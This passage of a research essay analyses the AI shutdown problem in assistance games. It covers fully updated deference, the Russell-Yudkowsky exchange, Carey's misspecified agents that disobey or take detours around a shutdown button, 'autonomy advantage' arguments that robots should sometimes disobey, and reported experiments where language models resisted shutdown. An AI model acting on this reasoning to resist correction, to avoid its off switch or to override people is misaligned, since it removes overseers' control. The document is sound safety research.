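In the Arbital example, an AI assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three candidate functions, U1, U2 and U3. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that people have values V1, V2 or V3, depending on which candidate is true, and that people pursuing those values would do fairly well under the true candidate.

The AI starts to optimise U1 and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at 50% each. It can now carry on with U1, switch to U2, switch to U3, optimise the average of U2 and U3, or shut down. Shutting down beats optimising the average when

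0.5 × U2(u) + 0.5 × U3(u) < 0.5 × U2(v2) + 0.5 × U3(v3).

Here u is the best outcome the AI can reach for the average, and v2 and v3 are the outcomes people would reach by pursuing V2 and V3.

In an invented example, the best achievable outcome for each candidate scores 1 under that candidate and 0 under the others, and a compromise between U2 and U3 scores 0.5 under both. People optimise less well and want something slightly different, so the outcome they achieve scores 0.7.

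| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on with U1 | 0 |
| Switch to U2 or to U3 | 0.5 |
| Optimise the average | 0.5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 0.7 |
| Resist shutdown, learn which candidate is true, then optimise it | 0.95 |

Without the last row, the AI shuts down, even though it thinks people will do worse than it could if it knew the truth. More candidates would strengthen this result. With a million equally likely candidates that have nothing in common, a guess is almost worthless, so the AI shuts down if it expects people to do even slightly better than nothing. The result fails when a compromise is good enough. If U2 counts paperclips and U3 counts staples, a universe filled half with each is probably better than anything people would do.

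Yudkowsky added the last row, which scores 0.95 here assuming that learning takes a little time and then succeeds. Extra candidates no longer favour shutdown, because the AI expects to find the right candidate however many there are. Scott Alexander retells the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People ask it to shut down, arguing that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them for the colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

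The comparison depends on what happens after shutdown. People would probably repair the AI and restart it, and if the AI expected the repaired version to score 0.97, it would prefer to shut down. But a repair may change the update rule, so that the new version learns a different utility function. Arbital treats this as the same problem applied to the update rule, since an agent that learns its goal has the same incentive to protect its update rule as an agent with a fixed goal has to protect that goal.

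Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that it cannot learn which candidate is true, and finds that this undermines its reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people to behave differently depending on which candidate is true, and if they do, it can learn by watching them. If people would instead do the same thing in every case, and that thing was fairly good under every remaining candidate, the AI could probably find something even better under all of them.

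### Fully updated, in the diagram

Learning removes no arrows from the CIRL diagram, so the graph still admits value of information for the human's next instruction, however many instructions the agent has already heard. Only the probabilities show that this value has been lost.

This can happen quickly in the running example. Suppose the assistant initially gives the project a 50% chance of being good, the owner gives the wrong instruction one time in ten, and her errors are independent. Each "go" multiplies the odds that the project is good by 9, and each "stop" divides them by 9. The assistant goes ahead when the odds are above 2 to 1.

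| Approvals heard so far | Chance the project is good | Value of hearing one more instruction | "Stop" orders needed to halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.5 | – |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0 | 3 |

After two approvals, a single "stop" lowers the chance that the project is good from 98.8% to 90%. The assistant learns something about Θ, but not enough to change its decision, so the instruction has no value of information. Hearing two more instructions before deciding would still be worth about 0.1, because both might be "stop". After three approvals, the assistant would need to hear three more instructions for its decision to change, and hearing them would be worth only 0.01. The assistant would keep asking forever if there were no penalty for asking, but any penalty per question would eventually make it stop.

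Certainty is therefore not required. A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, proposes that safety researchers who rely on an agent's uncertainty should think about the information it expects to gain instead. The post defines this as

E[ KL(P_{t+m} ‖ P_t) ],

where P_t is the agent's present belief, P_{t+m} is its belief m steps later, and KL measures how badly the first approximates the second. An agent that expects no further information acts on the probability-weighted average of its candidates, however unsure it is. For example, if the assistant puts the chance that the project is good at 75% and nothing can change this, it goes ahead for an expected 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

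The post's author adds that expected information gain goes to 0 fairly quickly under the agent's own policy. One reason is that the expected gains from all future steps cannot add up to more than the agent's current uncertainty, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for three equally likely candidates.

### Three ways for learning to end

An agent that has stopped learning may have learned Θ correctly. If so, ignoring the human does her little harm by her own standards and may help her. After two approvals and one "stop", the project in the running example is still 90% likely to be good, so going ahead is worth 7 to the owner on average, while obeying is worth 0. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* would accept such a system and calls it "aligned but not corrigible". Such an agent doesn't need to have learned everything. An example from the same discussion is a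 household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule but cleans fairly regularly. An agent that had learned Θ correctly would also take into account how much the owner minds being overruled.

The agent may instead be confident and wrong, even though it gave the truth some probability at the start. In the running example, this happens when the owner approves a bad project twice by mistake. She then says "stop", the assistant goes ahead, and she loses 20. A second "stop" would have halted it, if she had time to give one. If the prior and the human model are correct, such cases are as rare as the assistant thinks, about 1.2% after two approvals, but they can be common if either is wrong.

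In the last case, the true function was never among the agent's candidates. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so no evidence can make the agent consider it. The agent instead settles on whichever candidate best fits the evidence, or on an average of several that fit equally well. Alexander's paperclip AI, for example, can learn the right colour, but it has no candidate in which people don't want the universe filled with office supplies.

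### Russell's reply

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 CIRL and off-switch papers, objected that the AI in Yudkowsky's argument is certain of a terrible utility function, which could happen only if its designers gave every better one a prior of zero. With a broad prior, the AI would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if the prior excluded the true utility function, it might include one close enough that maximising it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had. Russell thought this would probably still be far better than what they could achieve unaided.

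Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when gathering more information would lose more value than it gains, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects that under any rule anyone can now state, the average of the remaining candidates would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Russell denies step 6, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a prior that would justify denying it.

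Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether it is progress for designers to specify how an AI learns values instead of specifying the values themselves. Russell compares this to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences. But he says that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people don't need to shut down, not one that would let them shut it down. He argues that if the designers got one line of the rule wrong, the AI would not let them correct it.

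Russell's remaining objection is to step 5. "Do nothing and keep observing" is also a plan, and the human might object to it, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line. The robot should therefore let her decide, as with any other plan in the off-switch game, unless it already knows what she will say.

The two models differ in what the human acts on. In the off-switch game, she acts on the same U that the robot tries to maximise. If she rejects a plan to keep observing, a robot that considers her rational must conclude that the plan is worse than shutdown. In Yudkowsky's example, people act on V, which only resembles U. They might press the button even when further learning would score 0.95 under U and shutdown only 0.7, and the AI would regard this as a mistaken veto. Russell's objection therefore works if the AI's target is what people actually want and they judge the plan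 correctly. Alexander similarly concludes that Russell is right if the AI cannot end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human utility, and that Yudkowsky is right if it can.

### Is it a separate problem?

Other defenders of utility uncertainty argue that Yudkowsky's objection combines two problems that have little to do with deference: the difficulty of finding a good prior, and the competitive pressure to build AIs that act effectively rather than ones that hold accurate beliefs. They reason that if the true utility function is among the candidates, an AI that refuses to shut down believes it can satisfy that function better than people can. Its refusal then helps people if it is right, and is otherwise an ordinary mistake of the kind that more capable AIs should make less often.

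Critics reply that some mistakes don't shrink as the AI becomes more capable. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* explains why by dividing the task in two. The easy part is learning about the world, which even a misaligned AI would do because knowledge is useful. The hard part is specifying a procedure that picks out our utility function from everything the AI has learned. Designers might, for example, have to define in advance what counts as a human. Aliens would use the same rules of Bayesian updating but would need a different procedure to pick out their own values. An AI with the wrong procedure could apply it perfectly and would not be mistaken by its own standards.

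The critics therefore agree that the prior and the update rule cause the trouble, but do not think this weakens the objection. Many of them expect designers to get these wrong and hoped that corrigibility would be a safeguard when they did. If deference depends on the same prior and update rule, it can fail in those same cases.

Designers could still use utility uncertainty as a stopgap. The problem is most serious once an AI has exhausted the useful evidence. That may be a long way off, and research on human judgement might improve the prior in the meantime. Designers could also let a system learn, and inspect what it has learned, before giving it any power. But some uncertainty would remain after the inspection, and an AI advanced enough to foresee the end of its learning might resist shutdown early, as step 5 predicts.

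### Can we ask more of a Bayesian?

The dispute resumed in the comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post in which Gillen (2025) doubts whether engineers can make AI corrigible by fixing problems as they find them. A commenter described an AI that does something it wrongly expects a person to like. She tells it never to do that again, and it updates its model of what people want. The commenter considered this the ideal level of corrigibility. Gillen answered that the behaviour is corrigible but the mechanism isn't, "because it stops being corrigible after some number of updates".

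The commenter denied this, arguing that people would change their minds if the sun stopped rising in the east, however many sunrises they had seen. He said that an AI that received about 30 bits of evidence against its view, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion coincidence, should suspect that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and look for new ones. He accepted that an AI would eventually stop listening to people who kept changing their minds without good reason, and argued that preventing this would require a rational agent never to notice that someone is confused or lying.

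The running example supports part of each position. The assistant always updates on "stop", and ten of these orders provide more than 30 bits of evidence. But it takes more orders to halt the assistant the more approvals it has heard, and after a hundred approvals it would take a hundred. A person trying to prevent an irreversible mistake may have time to give only one. The commenter was also wrong to claim that a Bayesian's next update is as likely to be downwards as upwards, because only the average change must be zero. After two approvals, for example, the assistant puts the chance of hearing "stop" next at 11%.

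His suggestion that the AI would look for new hypotheses is more promising, because it addresses the case in which the true hypothesis was never on the AI's list. An exact Bayesian with a fixed list cannot add hypotheses, so the suggestion works only if the AI is not one. The AI would also need a method for deciding how plausible each new hypothesis was and what human behaviour it predicted, and designers could get this method wrong too.

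### How much a shutdown request reveals

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes what an agent prefers before someone asks it to stop from what it prefers afterwards. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when asked. A request to shut down can likewise be a credible signal that changes an agent's beliefs, and so its preference. This challenges step 4, the claim that people eventually have nothing useful to tell the agent. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why the AI wouldn't update on the request and then carry on with its revised plan.

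An agent defers for longer to a signal that people rarely give by mistake, but enough earlier evidence can still outweigh it. Suppose the owner also has an emergency stop, which she would use on nine bad projects in ten but on only one good project in 10,000. Using it divides the odds that the project is good by 9,000, so the assistant obeys even after four ordinary approvals, but after five it goes ahead despite the stop.

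Thorstad also discusses experiments on language models, which are not CIRL agents. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and warned that requesting the next problem would cause the model to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it. This suggests that the content of a request affects how current models respond, but a single task with no serious harm at stake is weak evidence about an agent that has learned all it can.

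### Deference that survives learning

Yudkowsky thinks a corrigible AI would have to believe that even its fully updated view is worse than what people would do without it. He compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose, so each choice gives you a reason to prefer the other. Similarly, an AI that takes a shutdown attempt as a sign that all its further reasoning will go wrong might find shutting down the only option it can endorse. No one has shown that any decision theory produces this result.

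As Gillen describes the same requirement, the agent must never become confident in some parts of its own reasoning, even as it becomes confident about everything else. He thinks a toy prior that never updates certain beliefs is easy to build, but that doing the same in a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

Designers can also base deference on something other than uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* cites Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and would not need to be uncertain about their objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task, so no expected gain on another task can outweigh it.

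## Wrong priors and wrong reward functions: how the agent comes to ignore shutdown

An agent reasons with its own copy of the influence diagram, which can have the correct arrows but the wrong prior or reward function. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward in its copy, but the human's outcome depends on how that policy performs in the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a correct prior when they proved that an uncertain agent would not disable its off switch, and they left the effects of misspecification to future work.

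### A wrong prior in the running example

Suppose half of all projects like the one in the running example are good, but the assistant is 99% sure that this one is. The assistant knows that the owner gives the wrong instruction 5% of the time.

| | By the assistant's numbers (p = 0.99) | By the true numbers (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the project at once | 9.7 | −5 |
| Leave it to the owner | 9.4 | 4.25 |
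| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Chance the project is good after "stop" | 84% | 5% |
| Go ahead after "stop" | 5.2 | −18.5 |

The assistant carries out the project without asking because it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.4 from deferring. On average this loses the owner 5, when deferring would have gained her 4.25. She does no better if the assistant hears her order before it acts. One "stop" cuts its odds that the project is good from 99:1 to 99:19, so it is still 84% sure and still goes ahead. A second "stop" would lower that to 22% and halt the project, but the game has only one round, so she can give only one order.

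The assistant's only mistake here is about the project; its model of the owner is correct. A smaller mistake would have done no harm. With the owner's error rate at 5%, the assistant defers whenever its p is between about 9.5% and 97.4%, and her expected payoff stays at 4.25 throughout that range. If the assistant is overconfident and its p is above the range, it lowers her expected payoff by 9.25, to −5. If it is too cautious and its p is below the range, it switches itself off, which lowers her payoff by 4.25, to 0.

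The assistant also has no way to find out that it was wrong, because a CIRL agent never sees its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would receive the −20 and adjust. Everitt and colleagues note in their paper on reward tampering that a CIRL agent also cannot learn from data within the model how human behaviour depends on Θ. The designer has to specify this dependence, and the agent's inferences about Θ are highly sensitive to that specification and to the prior.

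### Values with a prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero, but enough evidence can raise a very small one. If the assistant gives the project a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, five "stop" orders are enough to make it halt the project, but if it gives the project no chance of being bad, it will continue even after a thousand.

Designers are more likely to leave something out of the model than to enter a zero on purpose. In many models, θ is a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as cost and speed. Suppose the owner rejects a project because it would expose a client's private records, but θ has no weight for privacy. The assistant then behaves as though it were certain that privacy is worth nothing to her.

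Suppose the assistant is certain that the project is good. If the human keeps saying "stop", the assistant can only conclude that she is making mistakes. At first, it gives a 90% chance that she errs 5% of the time and a 10% chance that her instructions are random. After three "stop" orders, it is 99% sure that they are random, so her attempts to correct it have led it to ignore her. In the discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author gives the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

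### Carey's sign error

Carey puts the mistake in the reward function instead. His AI chooses between two actions, a and a′. Action a is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a is worth either 2 or −50. Action a′ is worth 1. The human knows θ and orders one of the actions, and the AI then decides what to do. It assumes that she orders the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

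In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI's reward function sets the value of a to 2 + 52θ. The AI has the right prior over θ but assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong.

With the correct formula, the AI follows a sensible human's orders, and she gets 2 if θ is 0 and 1 if θ is 1, for an average of 1.5. With the faulty formula, the AI values a at either 2 or 54, which is more than the 1 it assigns to a′ in both cases, so it takes a whatever she orders. It also can't learn about θ from her order. By its formula, she should order a for either value of θ, so it treats an order of a′ as one of her random choices. Learning θ some other way would not help, because if the AI found out that θ is 1, it would raise its estimate of a from 28 to 54.

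The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and each such case loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9. The human therefore expects to lose whatever policy she follows. The best she can do is

0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (2 − 50)/2 = −1.05.

Carey next lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has chosen a but before the damage is done. The AI again decides whether to obey. A faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it disobeys, and the game is still not worth playing.

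Carey changes the game by hard-coding the AI to shut down on command. In the diagram, this adds a causal arrow from the shutdown order to the outcome, where before the order had only an information link to the AI's decision. The human can now order a′ first. A working AI obeys, for a reward of 1. A faulty AI takes a anyway, and the human shuts it down, for a reward of 0. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could do better still by ordering a and letting the AI run whenever θ is 0, which would raise the expected reward to 1.45. The override works because it does not depend on the AI's prior or reward function.

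With the numbers Carey chose to make his point, the game would be worth playing without an override if sign errors occurred in fewer than about 6% of cases. A larger loss would lower that threshold. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate can cause the same problem.

The disobedient robots in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* mostly pause or look for more information, but Carey's faulty AI takes the action that the human has just rejected.

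### Patches for the override

The override helps only if the AI reaches a state where the human can use it. Carey therefore adds a detour that avoids that state but leads to the same kind of outcome as *a*. He then changes what the AI receives for shutting down.

| Reward the AI receives for shutting down | Detour | What a faulty AI does | Value of the game to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Available | Takes the detour | Negative |
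| Very large | Available | Shuts down, and so does a working AI | 0 |
| As much as it expected on reaching the button | Costs it a little | Goes past the button and shuts down when told | Positive |
| As much as it expected on reaching the button | Pays it a little | Takes the detour | Negative |

The faulty AI's reward function gives no reward for shutting down, so under that function the human has no reason to stop the AI, and it doesn't expect her to do so deliberately. But she occasionally gives a random order, and the AI accounts for this. A detour that doesn't reduce its reward is therefore worth taking to avoid even a small chance of losing something it values at 28.

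A very large reward for shutting down removes the reason for the detour, but it also gives every AI, even one with the correct formula, a reason to shut down, so the human never gets any work out of them. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to set the size of a shutdown reward.

The last two rows use utility indifference, which Carey takes from Stuart Armstrong. An AI that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it should have no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In this version, designers base that reward on what the AI expects once it has reached the button. The AI can still prefer a route that never reaches the button, and even a trivial gain is enough to make it take one. Carey thinks such gains are realistic, since an AI might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. Avoiding the button can also represent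 an AI removing the parts of itself that carry out shutdowns, so he concludes that this version gives an AI no reliable reason to build successors that can be shut down.

Designers could instead base the compensation on the reward the AI would get if it avoided shutdown. The AI would then be exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown at every point, so nothing would determine which it did. It could let the human break ties, but then it would defer to her in every state where shutdown was possible, and there would be little reason to have given it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

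### A switch of last resort

People need a shutdown button when everything else has gone wrong, including the agent's response to ordinary instructions. The off-switch theorem covers only agents whose prior and reward function are free of errors, so Carey argues that it is no substitute for a working button. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to rely on many heuristics and approximations, any of which could contain a bug.

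Carey proposes a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously and can override anything the rest of the system does. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. All of this should hold even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within CIRL, but he does not construct one. The hard part is getting the system's incentives right, which his own patches failed to do. Later proposals, such as Nayebi's separate utility for deference and the altered goals of *Corrigibility Transformation*, are formal attempts to supply those incentives.

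Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback that addresses part of this. The agent learns about Θ in the usual way, but plans as if its present learning process would control all its future actions. It then gains nothing by stopping people from changing that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns a fixed reward function. However, the agent also won't protect the process from accidents, and the result requires that the process affect the world only through the agent's actions.

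*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* defends CIRL on the grounds that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and adds that CIRL's inventors apparently never claimed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the inventors, but methods differ in how much has to go right. Carey's module depends on a short piece of code and on the AI having no reason to get around it, whereas deference based on uncertainty depends on the whole prior, the whole reward function and the way the agent classifies actions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts Carey's conclusion that an agent with a wrong prior can remain incorrigible inside the framework built to prevent it.

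### When disobedience helps

Carey adapted his games from Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argues that a robot with a good model should sometimes disobey. At each step of their game, a human orders an action. The reward of an action is again a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights θ from the orders so far. It then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, whether or not the human ordered it.

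"Should Robots be Obedient?" measures the robot's autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys. The paper proves that this advantage is never negative if the robot acts on its correct posterior belief about θ. Such a robot will sometimes disobey unless the human is perfectly rational. If its prior gives the true θ some weight, it can learn to recognise her mistakes, and in the long run it obeys only her optimal orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains from its autonomy, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders give it less information about θ.

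Carey's AI does not contradict this theorem, because its reward function is wrong and so its beliefs about what is best are wrong too. The theorem also doesn't apply to the assistant with the wrong prior, whose autonomy advantage over an assistant that always obeys is −9.25.

Milli and colleagues tested a milder mistake in simulations with ten actions and ten features. They gave some robots too few features and others irrelevant extra ones. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their autonomy advantage could be negative. Those with extra features obeyed more than a robot with the correct features, but still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

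An invented example shows why this happens. A shop sells three loaves, priced at 1, 2 and 3, and the human orders the middle one because it is the freshest. If the robot considers only price, a positive weight on price makes the most expensive loaf best and a negative weight makes the cheapest best. No weight makes the middle loaf the single best choice, so the robot never follows this order. Suppose the robot also considers colour, which the human doesn't care about, and the middle loaf happens to be the darkest. The robot can then explain her order by a taste for dark bread, so it buys the right loaf even though it is wrong about why she wants it.

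Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of more complex models. They also favour estimating θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make her orders most probable and ignoring the prior. With a suitable limit on the size of the weights, a robot that does this follows her first order whenever some choice of weights would make that order the best one. A robot that uses the full posterior might not follow it, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

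### Testing the model before trusting it

The robot can use this property to check its own model. For an initial period it obeys every order and checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If nearly every order passes this test, the robot starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise it treats its list of features as probably wrong and keeps obeying. In the bread example, the order for the middle loaf would fail the test.

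Milli and colleagues call this kind of combination "policy mixing". In their simulations, with an initial period of ten orders, it raised the autonomy advantage of robots whose models were missing features, while robots with complete models did as well as before.

Carey answers with a counterexample. At every step, the human chooses a good action, a⁺, over a bad one, a⁻. The AI fails to distinguish them and records both as a. Whenever it selects a, it performs a⁻. During the initial period it predicts the human's choice perfectly, so it passes the test, and afterwards it performs a⁻ forever. If a⁺ is shutting down, the AI has learned to respond to every shutdown order by doing something else.

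The test would, however, catch the sign error in Carey's first game if the robot played it repeatedly with the same θ. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering a′, which the faulty formula never ranks first, so the robot would fail the test and keep obeying. Policy mixing can therefore detect a mistake that makes the human's orders unexpected to the robot, unless the mistake also distorts how the robot perceives those orders. It also requires a period in which the robot obeys and early mistakes are tolerable.

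### Options the human never had

A robot can also infer the wrong θ because it is mistaken about which options the human was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

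The robot interprets her choice c with the Boltzmann model,

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)),

where r_θ(c) is the reward of c to someone with preferences θ. The sum runs over every option c′ in C, the set of options the robot believes she considered. If C is wrong, the robot compares her choice with the wrong alternatives.

In the experiments, a simulated human showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and long journeys. The researchers varied the human's real options and those the robot assumed. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. It can be negative, because a mistake about her options occasionally leads to a better guess.

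| Could the human choose the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The worst class had a few very large failures, with regret as high as 24.7. In these cases, the human had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot didn't know about the worse route she had rejected and thought she could have taken better ones. She seemed to have chosen the longest route with the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

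The first two rows of the table mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the human would make the same choice from her real options as from the options the robot assumed she had. Swapping the two sets then changes the sign of the regret but not its size, so the expected regret is 0 when both arrangements are equally likely. But real mistakes about people's options are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the sets at random is unrealistic.

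They suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst class less likely. This advice wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume an extra option. It also wouldn't have helped in their most realistic experiment, where the human considered only routes that ended at the square labelled "goal", but the robot assumed that she had considered others too. Regret in that experiment was 0.67. A robot can recover more easily when the human does something it thought impossible, because it can then tell that its model is wrong and revert to a safe policy.

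### Would a broad prior help?

Russell replied to Yudkowsky that designers should give every plausible set of preferences some probability. The experiments with extra features support him, and so does Carey's game if we let the faulty AI doubt its formula. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the correct sign is minus, and assumes that the human orders at random 1% of the time. If its own formula were right, she would order a′ only once in 200 games. If the sign is minus and θ is 1, she would almost always order it. When she orders a′, the probability that the sign is minus and θ is 1 therefore rises from 0.5% to 50%. The expected value of a falls from 27.5 to −11, so the AI obeys. Any initial doubt above about 0.5% would be enough. The game is then worth 1.5, more than the human could get with the override.

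A little doubt therefore helps a lot when it covers the actual mistake. Carey objects that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Doubt about the sign would not help an AI that confuses a⁺ with a⁻, because that mistake is not about θ. Doubt that covers the mistake can still be too small. The assistant with p = 0.99 has a prior that includes the possibility that the project is bad, but gives it too little weight for one order to change its decision.

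A set of candidates can be huge and still narrow. AssistanceZero, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as the first scalable approach to assistance games, had at least 10^400 candidates, but all of them were house plans. None represented, for example, a player who wanted to be left alone.

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists more flexible statistical tools, including nonparametric models, which don't fix the form of the reward function in advance, the use of many different models, and "safe Bayes", a more cautious form of updating. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses a nonparametric prior called a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves instead of a few weights. In its example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from comparisons such as "6.5 is better than 3.5". After 30 comparisons, its estimate reproduces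 their preferences.

No number of error-free comparisons can determine the human's utility function, because any function that ranks the recipes in the same order fits the data equally well. This matters for deference because the agent needs to know how bad a mistake would be, which a ranking doesn't show. Someone who would lose 20 from a bad project and someone who would lose 1,000 both rank it below doing nothing. If the agent has only such rankings to go on, its view of which loss is more likely comes entirely from its prior, however much data it collects. The paper also assumes that the human and the agent both know the parameters of the prior and how noisy the human's choices are.

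Another commenter on the post argues that an irrational human is mostly not a problem if the agent knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior includes her true values. A co-author replies that designers can't eliminate errors in the human model, and would rather build agents that are also uncertain about that model. Experiments by Freedman and colleagues show that a broad prior over θ is not enough by itself. Some of their robots inferred the opposite of the true preferences, even though they started with a uniform prior that included them.

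## A wrong model of how the human behaves

A CIRL agent learns about Θ only by interpreting the human's actions, so a wrong human model can mislead it even if its prior and reward function are correct. Data can usually correct a table of probabilities, as when a forecaster compares old forecasts with the weather that followed. But a CIRL agent never sees θ or the reward, so it cannot check its human model this way, and the designer has to supply the model.

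Suppose the assistant in the running example has watched its owner judge thousands of projects, and she said "go" to 74% of them. If a share p of the projects is good and she gives the wrong instruction with probability ε, she says "go" with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Many combinations of p and ε give 74%.

| Share of good projects | Owner's error rate | Chance of good after "go" | Chance of good after "stop" | Best response |
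|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Obey |
| 80% | 10% | 97% | 31% | Obey |
| 100% | 26% | 100% | 100% | Always go ahead |
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 69% | Do the opposite of what she says |

Watching her for longer would measure the 74% more precisely, but it would not favour any row over the others.

### The Boltzmann model

Most designers fill this gap with the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the human and β is her assumed degree of rationality. With only two actions, the probability depends on the difference between their values:

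P(a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))).

Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer, and β determines how much rarer. For the owner, "go" is worth +10 if the project is good and −20 if it is bad, and "stop" is worth 0. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a project is good and then hears "stop".

| Assumed β | Chance she stops a good project | Chance she stops a bad project | Chance the project is good after "stop" | Assistant's response |
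|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 88% | 73% | Goes ahead |
| 0.2 | 12% | 98% | 52% | Obeys |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | Almost 100% | 6% | Obeys |

The prior and the order are the same in every row. Whether the assistant obeys depends on a number that the designer chose.

With plenty of data, a wrong β can do less harm than this. The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so someone with a β of 0.2 behaves exactly like someone with a β of 0.1 who cares twice as much about everything. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to treat an expert with an unexpected level of randomness as one with a rescaled reward. An algorithm that assumes the wrong β then learns a reward function that is too large or too small by a constant factor but ranks every option correctly. This works only if the rescaled function is among the algorithm's candidates.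 The assistant has only two candidates, +10 and −20, so it cannot conclude that the owner cares half as much as it thought, and it misjudges the project instead.

### Preferences and biases

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random noise, but many human mistakes are systematic. An agent that tries to learn a person's biases along with her preferences cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

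"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. So the person's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Further observation cannot help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible state. This makes the problem worse than the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, much of which an observer could resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

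An agent that knows nothing about the planner also can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. For every policy, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions.

Scientists often escape results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and consider four pairs that fit a person's behaviour perfectly:

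- She has no preferences, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
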